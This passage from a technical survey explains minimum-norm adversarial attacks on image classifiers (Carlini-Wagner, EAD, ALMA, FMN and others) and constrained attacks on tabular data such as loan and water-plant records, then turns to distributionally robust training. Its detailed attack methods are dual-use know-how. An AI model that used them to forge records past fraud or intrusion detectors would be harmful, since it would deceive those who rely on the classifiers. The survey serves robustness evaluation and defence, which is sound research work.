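The ℓ∞ norm needed a further modification because its gradient affects only the pixel with the largest change. Reducing that change lets another pixel's become the largest, and the attack alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with the sum of the amounts by which pixel changes exceed a threshold τ, and lowered τ by 10% each time all the changes were below it.

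### One image through the search

It remains to choose c. Take the cat image again, where dog trails by 3, and suppose that dog gains 10 for each unit of ℓ2 distance along the best direction. The two labels are then level at a distance of 0.3. At distance s the attack's objective is

s² + c · max(0, 3 − 10s)

For c below 0.06, the minimum is at s = 5c, which is too close to the original to change the label. For c of 0.06 or more, the minimum is at s = 0.3. Because the margin loss is a hinge, a finite weight is enough to give the exact answer.

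The attacker doesn't know this threshold. Suppose the search starts at 0.01, multiplies c by ten until an attack succeeds, and then keeps trying the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded:

| Run | c | Distance reached | Dog still trails by | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.32 | – | Yes |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.275 | 0.25 | No |
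| 4 | 0.0775 | 0.31 | – | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0663 | 0.302 | – | Yes |
| 6 | 0.0606 | 0.300 | – | Yes |

Runs 7 to 9 try 0.0578, 0.0592 and 0.0599. All three fail, and the attack returns the perturbation from run 6.

An ideal solver would have reached 0.3 in run 2. The longer distances in runs 2, 4 and 5 are invented to imitate a real network, where a large c sends the first steps along whichever route lowers the loss fastest, even if another route is shorter. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger perturbations. For 70% of images, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best over all c, and for 98% it was within 30%.

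In the comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps for each, or 200,000 steps per attack. The last 9,000 steps for each value usually made little difference, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

### Defensive distillation

The attack became famous for breaking a defence called defensive distillation. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, often 100, before the softmax. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 when using it. Earlier attacks had succeeded on 95% of images without the defence and on 0.5% with it.

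Carlini and Wagner showed that the defence mainly disabled the attacks' gradients. Training at T = 100 makes the logits about 100 times larger; their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. At T = 1 the softmax then gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. L-BFGS stops at once, but works again if the attacker uses the margin loss or divides the logits by T.

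The margin loss doesn't pass through the softmax, and the new attack using it succeeded on every image. For random targets, the average ℓ2 distance was 2.2 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.76 and 0.33 for an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner call the increase marginal. The distance nearly doubled on CIFAR-10, but the perturbations were still small, and on MNIST the distance did not correlate with the temperature.

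Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They changed the loss to max(z_other − z_target, −κ), which reaches its minimum only when the target logit exceeds the largest other logit by at least κ. With κ = 40, nearly all adversarial examples made on an ordinary MNIST network also fooled the distilled one.

### EAD and the ℓ1 norm

An ℓ1 penalty favours perturbations that leave most pixels unchanged. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added one to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

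c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖²

When β = 0, this is the earlier attack. The name stands for "elastic-net attack", and "elastic net" is the statistical term for a mixture of ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties.

The ℓ1 norm has a kink wherever a pixel's change is zero. The penalty's gradient has the same magnitude β on either side of the kink, so ordinary gradient steps tend to cross zero instead of landing on it. Chen and colleagues first tried the change of variables with Adam and found that β had little effect. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average ℓ1 distance only from 22.46 to 22.27.

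They switched to iterative shrinkage-thresholding, which handles the kink separately:

1. Take a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, leaving out the ℓ1 term.
2. If a pixel now differs from the original by β or less, restore its original value.
3. Move every other pixel back towards its original value by β, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.

With β = 0.01, changes of (0.03, −0.004, −0.02) become (0.02, 0, −0.01). The middle pixel returns exactly to its original value. With this solver, the same increase in β cut the average ℓ1 distance from 22.63 to 13.56.

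EAD still searched over c, running 1,000 steps for each of nine values. In a comparison with random targets and β = 0.001, EAD and Carlini and Wagner's attack both succeeded on every image. When EAD kept the successful image with the smallest ℓ1 distance, that distance averaged 6.07 on CIFAR-10, against 13.62 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. EAD's ℓ2 distance was larger, at 0.61 against 0.39, because concentrating the change in fewer pixels makes each change bigger.

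### Starting from the wrong side

Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier adversarial attack*, avoided the search by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong. They add increasing amounts of random noise to the original until the label changes, and then minimise

size of δ − t · log(z_other − z_correct)

where z_other is now the highest output for any wrong class. Here the logarithmic barrier applies to the misclassification instead of the budget, and it keeps the image on the wrong side. Its weight t starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a quarter after each round, which lets the image move closer to the boundary. If a step does cross the boundary, the attack goes halfway back towards the previous point, repeatedly if necessary, until the model is wrong again.

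In the cat example, with squared distance as the size, the barrier's minimum is at 0.419 for t = 0.1. By the fifteenth round, t is about 0.0018 and the minimum is at 0.303. Every weight on this schedule gives a successful attack, so one pass is enough. With the default ℓ2 settings, a pass takes 15 rounds of up to 200 steps each.

On undefended networks, Finlay and colleagues' attack had about the same mean ℓ2 distance as Carlini and Wagner's on MNIST (1.29 against 1.27) and less than half the distance on ImageNet (0.38 against 0.89). But Finlay and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack at a software library's default settings, which may explain some of the gap.

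The results for adversarially trained networks were mixed. On CIFAR-10, LogBarrier fooled the model on 48.1% of images within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while iterated FGSM fooled it on 54.9%. LogBarrier did better on the hardest images. It needed a budget of 0.096 to fool the model on 90% of images, while iterated FGSM needed 0.138.

### What the search costs

The main complaint about penalty attacks is that they repeat the whole optimisation for every weight. Rony and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with nine values of the weight c and up to 10,000 steps for each. Even with early stopping, it took about 54,000 gradient computations on MNIST, and 1,000 ImageNet images took more than 35 hours. Their attack, DDN, which adjusts a budget during the optimisation, took ten minutes and found smaller perturbations on average, though it failed on 0.4% of the images.

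A fixed weight cannot replace the search over c. Rony and colleagues found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. The cat example suggests why. If the target trails by m and gains a per unit of distance, the smallest c that works is 2m/a², so an image with a tenth of the slope needs a hundred times the weight for the same m. This also fits their observation that adversarially trained models often need a larger c, since such training tends to flatten the model's response. When they allowed only 100 steps at one fixed c, tuned for the dataset, the attack reached the hardest target label for 31.7% of MNIST images, compared with all of them under the full search.

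A longer search doesn't always help either. Rony and colleagues' 2020 paper on augmented Lagrangian attacks reports that Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 3% of images against one robustly trained MNIST model. Running the attack for ten times as many steps barely changed its success rate across the four models they tested.

Carlini and Wagner point out that none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for a real attacker but far too slow for adversarial training.

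In return, the penalty method works with any distance that has a usable gradient, whereas DDN relies on projection. In the 2020 paper, Rony and colleagues replaced the ℓ2 norm in Carlini and Wagner's attack with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. On CIFAR-10, the modified attack reached a median distance of 0.0047, compared with 0.054 for an attack designed for LPIPS, but it needed about six times as many passes through the network.

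The loss is just as easy to replace. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) adapts the attack to models that combine images and text, using the change in the image's internal representation as the loss. It fixes c at values from 0.1 to 2 to set the severity of the attack and does no search. (The printed algorithm minimises that change, which would leave the image as it was, so the intended sign is presumably the opposite.)

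### What replaced these attacks

Carlini and Wagner's attack still appears as a reference point. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), for instance, describes it as stronger but more expensive than FGSM. Specialists now use other methods. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, assembled seven minimum-norm solvers to evaluate defences, and neither Carlini and Wagner's attack, EAD nor LogBarrier is among them. From these seven they selected a combination for each norm, with at most 500 steps per run:

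- For ℓ2, they chose ALMA (the augmented Lagrangian attack from Rony and colleagues' 2020 paper), the primal-dual attack PDGD, and APGDmin, a version of PGD that adjusts its budget during the run.
- For ℓ1, they chose APGDmin, PDPGD (a relative of PDGD that can handle kinks) and FMN, which also adjusts its budget.

The margin loss has outlasted the search over weights. According to Cinà and colleagues, most attacks now use cross-entropy, the difference between logits (the margin), or a scaled version of that difference. The scaled version divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying every logit by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, leaves the loss unchanged.

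## Adjusting the penalty weight during the search

Carlini and Wagner's attack uses most of its computation on runs with the wrong weight. An alternative is to adjust the weight while optimising the perturbation, raising it as long as the model classifies the image correctly and lowering it once the model misclassifies it. It is hard to choose how much to change the weight at each step. Raising it too slowly wastes steps, and raising it too far pushes the image well past the nearest misclassified point.

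### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method supplies a rule for these changes. Let s be the size of the perturbation and m the margin by which the correct label leads, so that a minimum-norm attack has to bring m down to zero. The method minimises

s(δ) + P(m(δ), ρ, μ)

where P is a penalty on the margin, μ is the current estimate of the multiplier, and ρ, the penalty parameter, controls how sharply P curves. It works in two loops:

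1. The inner loop holds μ and ρ fixed and approximately minimises the objective over δ, starting from the previous solution.
2. The outer loop sets μ to the slope of P at the margin just reached. If the margin has hardly shrunk since the last round, it also multiplies ρ by a fixed factor, typically between 2 and 100.

Rony and colleagues require that the slope of P never be negative and that it equal μ when the margin is zero, so that μ stops changing once the image reaches the boundary between two labels. As ρ grows, the slope must go to infinity when the model classifies the image correctly and to zero when it misclassifies the image.

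A common choice of P has the slope max(0, μ + ρm). Take the cat image from the previous section, where the size is s² for a distance s and dog trails by 3 − 10s. The answer is s = 0.3 and the correct multiplier is 0.06, the threshold that the search over c needed nine runs to pin down. Starting from μ = 0 with ρ = 0.18, the outer loop gives:

| Round | μ | Distance reached | Dog still trails by | New μ |
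|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.297 | 0.03 | 0.0594 |
| 3 | 0.0594 | 0.2997 | 0.003 | 0.05994 |

The error shrinks tenfold in each round although ρ never changes. A quadratic penalty without a multiplier would need a ρ of about 20 to get as close as round 3, and the objective would then curve 100 times as sharply. The label never changes in this example because each round stops slightly short of the boundary. A practical attack therefore has to aim slightly past the boundary, or rely on steps that overshoot it and keep the best successful perturbation.

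### ALMA: updating everything at once

Rony and colleagues found this textbook version too slow for attacks. A typical attack takes a few hundred steps, enough for only a few complete inner loops, and it is hard to tell when an inner loop has converged. Their attack, ALMA, merges the two loops and updates μ at every step.

It also replaces the margin with the scaled version, which is 3/(7 − 1) = 0.5 for logits of 7, 4 and 1. The scaled margin can never exceed 1, whatever the scale of the logits, so the same starting values of μ and ρ can serve every model. ALMA starts both at 1 and repeats these steps:

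1. Compute the scaled margin and the slope of P there.
2. Replace μ with a moving average, αμ + (1 − α) × slope.
3. Keep μ within a safeguarding interval, from 10⁻⁶ to 10¹², for numerical stability.
4. Take a gradient step on s + P and clip the pixels to their range.
5. Every ten steps, multiply ρ by 1.2 if no step has yet fooled the model and the scaled margin has fallen by less than 5% since the last check.

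At the end, the attack returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the model at any step.

For this to work, the penalty function has to change the weight quickly. For a positive scaled margin m, the slope of ALMA's function is μ + 2μρm + ½ρ²m². With μ = ρ = 1 and m = 0.5 this is 2.125, whereas the function in the cat example would give 1.5. For a negative margin the slope is μ/(1 − ρm)², or 0.44 at m = −0.5, so the weight falls once the model is wrong. Rony and colleagues also tried a function that had been more robust in an earlier comparison on general optimisation problems. In attacks it raised μ too slowly, so ρ had to rise instead, which generally leads to larger final perturbations.

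Updating μ at every step makes it unstable. In an illustration on a single MNIST image, μ repeatedly spiked without averaging, and each spike enlarged the perturbation because the penalty outweighed the perturbation's size in the objective. The final ℓ2 size was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with α = 0.9, though one image is not enough to establish how much averaging helps in general. Too much averaging makes μ slow to adjust, so ALMA uses α = 0.5 for runs of 100 steps and 0.9 for runs of 1,000.

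The remaining setting is the step length, which ALMA sets for each image so that the first step produces a perturbation of a given size, such as 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm. The step length stays constant until the attack first succeeds, then shrinks to a hundredth of its initial value. Using a new distance requires choosing only the size of the first perturbation, and Rony and colleagues suggest about a tenth of the expected final distance.

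### How much the single run saves

The main ℓ2 comparison covers four MNIST models, three CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models, some of them adversarially trained. The distances are medians for each model, averaged geometrically over the models:

| Attack | Forward passes per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 67,000–86,000 | – | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| APGD with a search over budgets | 5,300–12,300 | 2.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
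| DDN | 1,000 | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| FMN | 1,000 | 1.77 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| ALMA | 1,000 | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DDN | 100 | 1.86 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| ALMA | 100 | 2.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

(APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no MNIST median because it almost always failed on one of the models.)

ALMA matched or beat the search over weights with about a seventieth of the computation. With 1,000 steps, it succeeded on every image in all three datasets, which neither DDN nor FMN did. It was less effective with 100 steps. On the MNIST model that defeated Carlini and Wagner's attack, ALMA's median perturbation size was 4.96 after 100 steps and 1.26 after 1,000, compared with 1.46 and 0.97 for DDN. The multiplier evidently needs more steps to settle when the model is hard to fool.

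ALMA did worse than FMN for the ℓ1 norm on ImageNet, with a median perturbation norm of 12.10 at 1,000 steps against FMN's 7.58. Rony and colleagues point out that FMN failed on about 6% of the images. These failures do not explain FMN's lower median, because each one counts as a perturbation larger than any budget and so can only raise the median.

### A game between two players

ALMA adjusts its weight according to the margin, a proxy for the attacker's goal of changing the label. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) uses the label itself. It describes the search as a game in which one player chooses the perturbation and the other chooses the weight on misclassification. The second player raises the weight to penalise the first for leaving the label unchanged.

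In an ordinary Lagrangian, the first player minimises an objective and the second maximises the same one. That fails here because the error constraint is 1 while the model is right and 0 once it is wrong, which gives the first player no useful gradient. The second player, who sets the weight, can still use this constraint because the derivative of "weight times error" with respect to the weight is just the error.

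Matyasko and Chau therefore give the players different objectives, called proxy-Lagrangians:

- The perturbation's player minimises λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + exp(m)), where m is the margin between the logits. The logarithm is a smooth substitute for the error.
- The weight's player maximises λ₂ times the true error.

The two weights are positive and add up to 1, so only their ratio matters. At each step the attack updates both the perturbation and the weights. The weight on misclassification rises while the model classifies the input correctly. Once the model misclassifies it, that weight falls and the weight on perturbation size rises. As in ALMA, a moving average smooths these changes.

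Because the objectives differ, one player's gain is no longer the other's loss, and the usual argument for a saddle point does not apply. Matyasko and Chau rely on an earlier theorem, under which the game has a Φ-correlated equilibrium. This means that, averaged over the whole sequence of moves, the first player would not have done better with any single fixed perturbation, and the second would not have done better with any rule that swaps each chosen weight for another. The condition is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. It also implies little about the particular perturbation that the attack returns, and gradient descent is guaranteed to meet the first player's part of the condition only when the loss is convex. The theory therefore motivates the updates but does not guarantee that the attack finds the smallest perturbation.

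The basic version of the attack is PDGD. PDPGD adds a proximal step for norms with kinks or jumps: it takes a gradient step on the smooth loss alone, then applies a formula that trades the size of the result against its distance from where the gradient step ended. EAD's shrinkage is the ℓ1 case. The formula depends on the norm, as the change (0.05, −0.02, 0.01) illustrates:

| Norm | What the proximal step does | Result |
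|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | moves every entry towards zero by 0.02 | (0.03, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | shortens the whole vector by 0.02 | (0.032, −0.013, 0.006) |
| ℓ∞ | trims the largest entries by 0.02 in total | (0.03, −0.02, 0.01) |
| ℓ0 (number of nonzero entries) | removes entries below a threshold, here 0.03 | (0.05, 0, 0) |

Matyasko and Chau compared attacks by the robust accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10, averaged over three models and five budgets. Lower figures mean a stronger attack:

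| Norm | PGD, 100 restarts | Best other rival | Primal-dual, 10 restarts | Primal-dual, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 31.65 | 31.61 (FAB) | 31.24 | 30.83 |
| ℓ2 | 36.90 | 36.63 (FAB) | 36.09 | 35.89 |
| ℓ1 | 26.46 | 20.76 (EAD) | 19.59 | 18.36 |
| ℓ0 | 35.23 | 30.51 (CornerSearch) | 27.33 | 25.00 |

(FAB repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a plane, and CornerSearch samples combinations of influential pixels.)

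The gains are small for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and substantial for the sparse norms. They also depend on restarting the attack from 10 or 100 random points to avoid poor local solutions. Each run takes 500 steps and needs no search over weights. For ℓ2 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack took 1,157 seconds with 10 restarts and 10,054 seconds with 100. DDN took 165 seconds and left an average robust accuracy of 37.77%, less than two points higher than this attack did. Carlini and Wagner's attack took 15,230 seconds.

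### Moving the budget instead

DDN limits the size of the perturbation with an adjustable budget instead of using a penalty weight. It reduces the budget by a few per cent if the current image fools the model and increases it by a few per cent otherwise. Between these changes, it takes a gradient step to increase the loss and rescales the perturbation to exactly the new budget. The budget is easier to adjust than a weight because it has the same units as the perturbation size being minimised.

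In the cat example, DDN with a starting budget of 1 and 5% changes would need 24 reductions to get below 0.3. The attack would then fail to produce the dog label, and the budget would rise to 0.307. The attack would keep alternating around the boundary, with the 5% changes limiting how closely it could settle.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, address both delays in their attack, FMN. Until the first success, FMN sets the budget to

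‖δ‖ + m/‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the margin. The norm of g is the one that gives the fastest possible change per unit of perturbation: ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget, as in FGSM. In the cat example the first estimate is 3/10 = 0.3, which is already correct because the margin there is linear. After the first success, FMN raises or lowers the budget by a percentage that shrinks to 0.01% by the end of the run. Whenever it lowers the budget, it also makes sure that the new one is no larger than the smallest successful perturbation so far.

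FMN also projects the perturbation onto the budget, whereas DDN rescales it. Projection leaves a perturbation that is already small enough unchanged, so the attack can explore the inside of the ball. Pintor and colleagues consider this essential for sparse norms, where forced rescaling makes it hard to find a good direction. For ℓ0, the projection keeps the largest changes and sets the rest to zero. FMN also uses the margin as its loss instead of DDN's cross-entropy.

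Pintor and colleagues ran the attacks on a CIFAR-10 model that Mądry's group had trained adversarially. The median ℓ2 distance after 1,000 queries was 0.61 for FMN, 0.64 for DDN and 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. These figures use the best of 10 to 16 runs per image, with different settings or starting points. With one setting for all images, the medians were 0.67 for FMN, 0.66 for DDN and 0.86 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Adjusting a budget during the search thus depends less on tuning than trying a fixed number of penalty weights does. DDN came within 10% of its final result after 13 queries on average, and FMN after 28.

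These results do not show which single-run attack is best. Pintor and colleagues usually found smaller ℓ2 perturbations with FMN than with DDN on MNIST, while Rony and colleagues found the reverse on average, with FMN failing on 4% of images. Each group was testing its own attack and chose its own settings, which is a reason to prefer independent tests such as AttackBench.

### Are penalties slow and projections narrow?

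When they introduced ALMA, Rony and colleagues divided earlier attacks into penalty methods, which work with almost any distance but are slow, and faster methods designed for a particular distance. Running times suggest that penalty methods are slow because they repeat the search for different penalty weights, not because they use a penalty. On the CIFAR-10 model above, Pintor and colleagues measured 25.9 milliseconds per query for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 24.1 for DDN and 24.9 for FMN. A penalty step takes only slightly longer than a projection step because passes through the network take up most of the time in both. ALMA and PDGD are fast because they do not restart the search for each weight.

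Attacks that use projection can also support more than one norm. DDN handles only ℓ2, but FMN works for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. FMN needs a quick way to find the nearest point within a perturbation budget, and one exists for all four norms.

The penalty method ALMA needs a distance with a useful gradient, which ℓ0 lacks and ℓ∞ provides for only one pixel at a time. PDPGD can handle both norms, but it needs a formula designed for each. Its ℓ∞ formula contains a projection onto an ℓ1 ball, so penalty and projection methods sometimes share the same computation.

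Penalties keep a clear advantage for distances that have gradients but no simple projection, such as CIEDE2000, which measures how different two colours look. With 1,000 steps, ALMA reached a median CIEDE2000 distance of 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 on ImageNet. A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack for the same distance reached 0.93 and 1.39 with about six times as many passes.

The results for LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, are more mixed. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, ALMA's median was 0.0012, against 0.0032 for the search over weights. On two adversarially trained models, the search did better, with 0.0050 against 0.0101 and 0.0064 against 0.0182, but it used about eight times as many passes as ALMA.

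### Several constraints, and constraints that jump

An image attack usually has one difficult constraint, but a forged loan application has many because the applicant's figures must remain consistent with each other. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) gives each consistency rule its own multiplier and penalty parameter. Misclassification has another pair, and the attack aims slightly past the decision boundary to make sure that the label changes.

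At each step, the attack moves the perturbation down the gradient and then sets each multiplier μ to max(0, μ + ρ × violation), as in the cat example. At regular intervals, it raises ρ for the constraints that the altered record still violates, up to a limit such as 10,000. Because each constraint has its own ρ, the attack can increase the weight on one that keeps being violated without making the others harder to optimise.

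Nishad and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the record fools the classifier and obeys the rules. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, the success rates in per cent were:

| Data | PGD | MoEvA2, small | New attack, 300 steps | MoEvA2, large | New attack, 625 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0.0 | 19.4 | 45.2 | 69.4 | 56.6 |
| Network traffic | 2.2 | 63.4 | 83.8 | 95.6 | 94.4 |
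| Medical device traffic | 12.6 | 95.2 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| Water treatment | 32.8 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Water distribution | 1.0 | 3.8 | 25.6 | 28.0 | 28.8 |

MoEvA2 is an evolutionary algorithm that improves a population of altered records, and its "large" version uses ten times the population and about twice as many steps. PGD does poorly because it does not account for the rules. The large version of MoEvA2 does about as well as the new attack on most of the data and clearly better on loans, where the new attack, which uses gradients, may be stopping at local solutions. But a step of the large version took 2,030 milliseconds on loans, against 326 for the new attack, and at least 70 times as long as the new attack on the other data. The two water datasets came without explicit rules, so Nishad and colleagues learned one linear relation between the sensor readings from normal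 records. This constraint is much simpler than the physics of a real plant.

Limiting the number of changed pixels raises a different problem, because the count jumps as soon as a pixel changes. The exact penalty method of Kanzow and Weiß replaces the jump with a smooth problem in more variables. Suppose the penalty is λ for each changed entry. For each entry δᵢ, the method adds a variable yᵢ ≥ 0, requires δᵢyᵢ = 0, and adds λyᵢ(yᵢ − 2) to the objective. If δᵢ = 0, yᵢ can move to 1, where this term reaches its minimum of −λ, but if δᵢ ≠ 0, the constraint forces both yᵢ and the term to 0. Changing an entry therefore raises the term by exactly λ, however large the change is.

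The method then replaces the requirement δᵢyᵢ = 0 with a penalty β|δᵢ|yᵢ. If we solve for the best yᵢ, the extra cost of changing an entry becomes

λ(1 − max(0, 1 − β|δᵢ|/(2λ))²)

With λ = 1 and β = 100, the penalty is 0.75 for a change of 0.01 and reaches its maximum of 1 for changes of 0.02 or more. An ℓ1 penalty would keep growing with the size of the change, which discourages the few large changes that a sparse attack needs. Raising β during the search steepens the penalty's slope near zero, and the penalty approaches the original jump.

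Kanzow and Weiß prove that, under a condition on the remaining constraints, a finite β is enough for every local solution of the original problem to also be a local solution of the penalised problem. They prove a similar result for stationary points, which matters more in practice because gradient methods stop at them. But each set of changed pixels can have its own local solution, and the method is not guaranteed to find the best set.

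### Adjusting a penalty inside a fixed budget

A multiplier can also help when the budget stays fixed. Transfer attacks construct a perturbation on one model and use it against others whose weights are unknown. Stronger attacks tend to push many pixels to the limit of the budget, which leaves visible speckles. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty λ‖δ‖∞ to such attacks while keeping the budget.

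The penalty and the budget both have kinks, and together they have no simple proximal formula. Dai and colleagues separate them with the identity

λ‖δ‖∞ = maximum of δᵀv over all v with ‖v‖₁ ≤ λ

For δ = (0.05, −0.02, 0.01), the best v puts all of λ on the first entry. At each step, the attack subtracts a multiple of the current v from its usual update and projects the perturbation onto the budget. It then moves v towards the new perturbation and projects v onto the ℓ1 ball. This increasingly penalises pixels with large changes. The pattern of v adapts during the run while λ stays fixed. Dai and colleagues chose λ by a sweep for each base attack, so their method still needs tuning, although it avoids a separate search for each image.

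The experiments covered seven base attacks on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Success rates are averages over the model used to build the perturbation and seven others. For a momentum version of iterated FGSM, the success rate rose from 42.9% to 44.2% and the LPIPS distance fell from 0.289 to 0.198. For the strongest base attack, the success rate fell from 96.1% to 95.7% and LPIPS fell from 0.293 to 0.257. LPIPS fell by 17% on average.

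A smaller budget would also make perturbations less visible, so Dai and colleagues varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 for five of the attacks. At equal success rates, the versions with the penalty still scored better on most image-quality measures over most of that range. The largest pixel change usually equalled the full budget, with or without the penalty. They suggest that the penalty improves image quality by leaving fewer pixels at that limit. They measured image quality automatically and did not test whether people notice the difference.

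## Penalising the average size of perturbations

With one penalty weight for a whole dataset, some images get large perturbations and others get none. This uneven allocation is the best strategy when the budget limits only the average perturbation, but it is a drawback when every image has the same budget. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) bases its training method on an average budget. Limiting the average instead of each perturbation removes the duality gap for any continuous loss. If the loss is also smooth, a large enough penalty makes each perturbation easy to find.

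### A budget for the whole dataset

The method belongs to distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the decision that does best under the worst probability distribution in a given set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Many implausible distributions share the same mean and variance, so later researchers turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data.

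A dataset is a distribution with equal weight on every image. An attacker can move an image's weight to a perturbed version or split it among several. A function c(δ), such as ‖δ‖ or ‖δ‖², measures the size of a move by δ, and changing the label counts as a move of infinite size. The Wasserstein distance between the original and altered distributions is the smallest average move size needed to turn one into the other. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within distance ρ of the original, so ρ limits the average move size.

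The three images with different initial slopes from the section on exact penalties show how penalising the average size differs from fixing a budget for each image. At λ = 1 they received perturbations of size 1, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.4, and their average loss is 0.57. Perturbing each image by 0.4 gives an average loss of only 0.45. The penalty achieves a higher loss because its shared weight leads to larger perturbations for the images whose loss rises fastest.

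### Why the duality is exact

Sinha and colleagues rely on a duality theorem by Jose Blanchet and Karthyek Murthy, for which they give a shorter proof under stronger assumptions. If the loss and the cost are continuous and ρ is positive, the highest average loss within the Wasserstein ball equals

minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + average over images of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ) − λc(δ) ] }

The expression in square brackets is an ordinary penalised attack on one image. For a single image with a fixed budget, this formula gives only an upper bound. In the example with four possible sizes, the bound was 2.25, while the true worst case was 1.7.

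With an average budget, the attacker can reach 2.25 by moving half of the image's weight to size 1 and half to size 3.

The same mixing works for any loss. An attacker can apply the best plan for an average budget of 1 to half of every image's weight, and the best plan for an average budget of 3 to the other half. The combined plan stays within an average budget of 2, and its loss is the average of the two losses. The highest average loss is therefore concave in ρ, which is the condition for a valid multiplier. With a fixed budget, the same conclusion required a concave loss. That is unnecessary here because the attacker mixes weights instead of evaluating the loss at a midpoint between two perturbations.

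An attacker cannot split one image between two perturbations, but can choose between them at random. With many images, the ability to split one makes little difference. Suppose a dataset has 101 copies of the four-size image and the attacker must choose one perturbation for each. Fifty copies at size 1, fifty at size 3 and one at size 2 give an average loss of 2.245, which reduces the gap from 0.55 to 0.55/101.

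The theorem does not make the penalised attacks easier to solve, and it does not give the λ that corresponds to a given ρ. Sinha and colleagues fix λ in advance and accept the resulting average budget.

### A large penalty makes the search easy

From here on the cost is ½‖δ‖² with the ℓ2 norm, so the attacker maximises

L(x + δ) − (λ/2)‖δ‖²

(Sinha and colleagues leave out the factor of ½ in their experiments, so their weights are half as large as those given here.)

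Suppose the input gradient is M-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most M per unit of distance. If the loss is twice differentiable, every eigenvalue of its Hessian H then lies between −M and M. The penalty lowers each eigenvalue by λ, so the eigenvalues of the penalised objective lie between −M − λ and M − λ. If λ > M, they are all negative, and the objective curves downward by at least λ − M in every direction. It is therefore strongly concave and has exactly one maximum. For example, if M = 50, setting λ = 60 guarantees a downward curvature of at least 10.

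Gradient ascent takes a simple form here. The gradient of the penalised objective is g(x + δ) − λδ, and a step of length 1/λ along it gives

new δ = g(x + δ) / λ

If two perturbations are a distance d apart, their gradients differ by at most Md, so after one step the perturbations are at most (M/λ)d apart. The update leaves the maximiser unchanged, so each step multiplies the distance to it by at most M/λ, which is called linear convergence. Clipping the pixels to their range preserves this rate, because projecting two points onto a box never moves them further apart.

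The maximiser also satisfies λ‖δ‖ ≤ ‖g(x)‖ + M‖δ‖, so its size is at most ‖g(x)‖/(λ − M). A larger weight therefore speeds up the search but weakens the attack:

| λ | Steps to cut the error a hundredfold | Error left after 15 steps | Largest possible size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1M | 49 | 24% | 10 × ‖g(x)‖/M |
| 1.5M | 12 | 0.2% | 2 × ‖g(x)‖/M |
| 2M | 7 | 0.003% | 1 × ‖g(x)‖/M |
| 10M | 2 | practically none | 0.11 × ‖g(x)‖/M |

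The training loop is almost the same as in ordinary adversarial training. For each image, the trainer starts at δ = 0, runs gradient ascent on the penalised objective and updates the weights on the perturbed image. The penalty pulls the perturbation back towards zero at every step, which replaces the projection in PGD.

### The gradient at the maximiser

To update the model's weights θ, the trainer needs the gradient of the penalised maximum with respect to θ. By Danskin's theorem, as in ordinary adversarial training, this equals the gradient of the loss with δ held fixed at the maximiser δ*.

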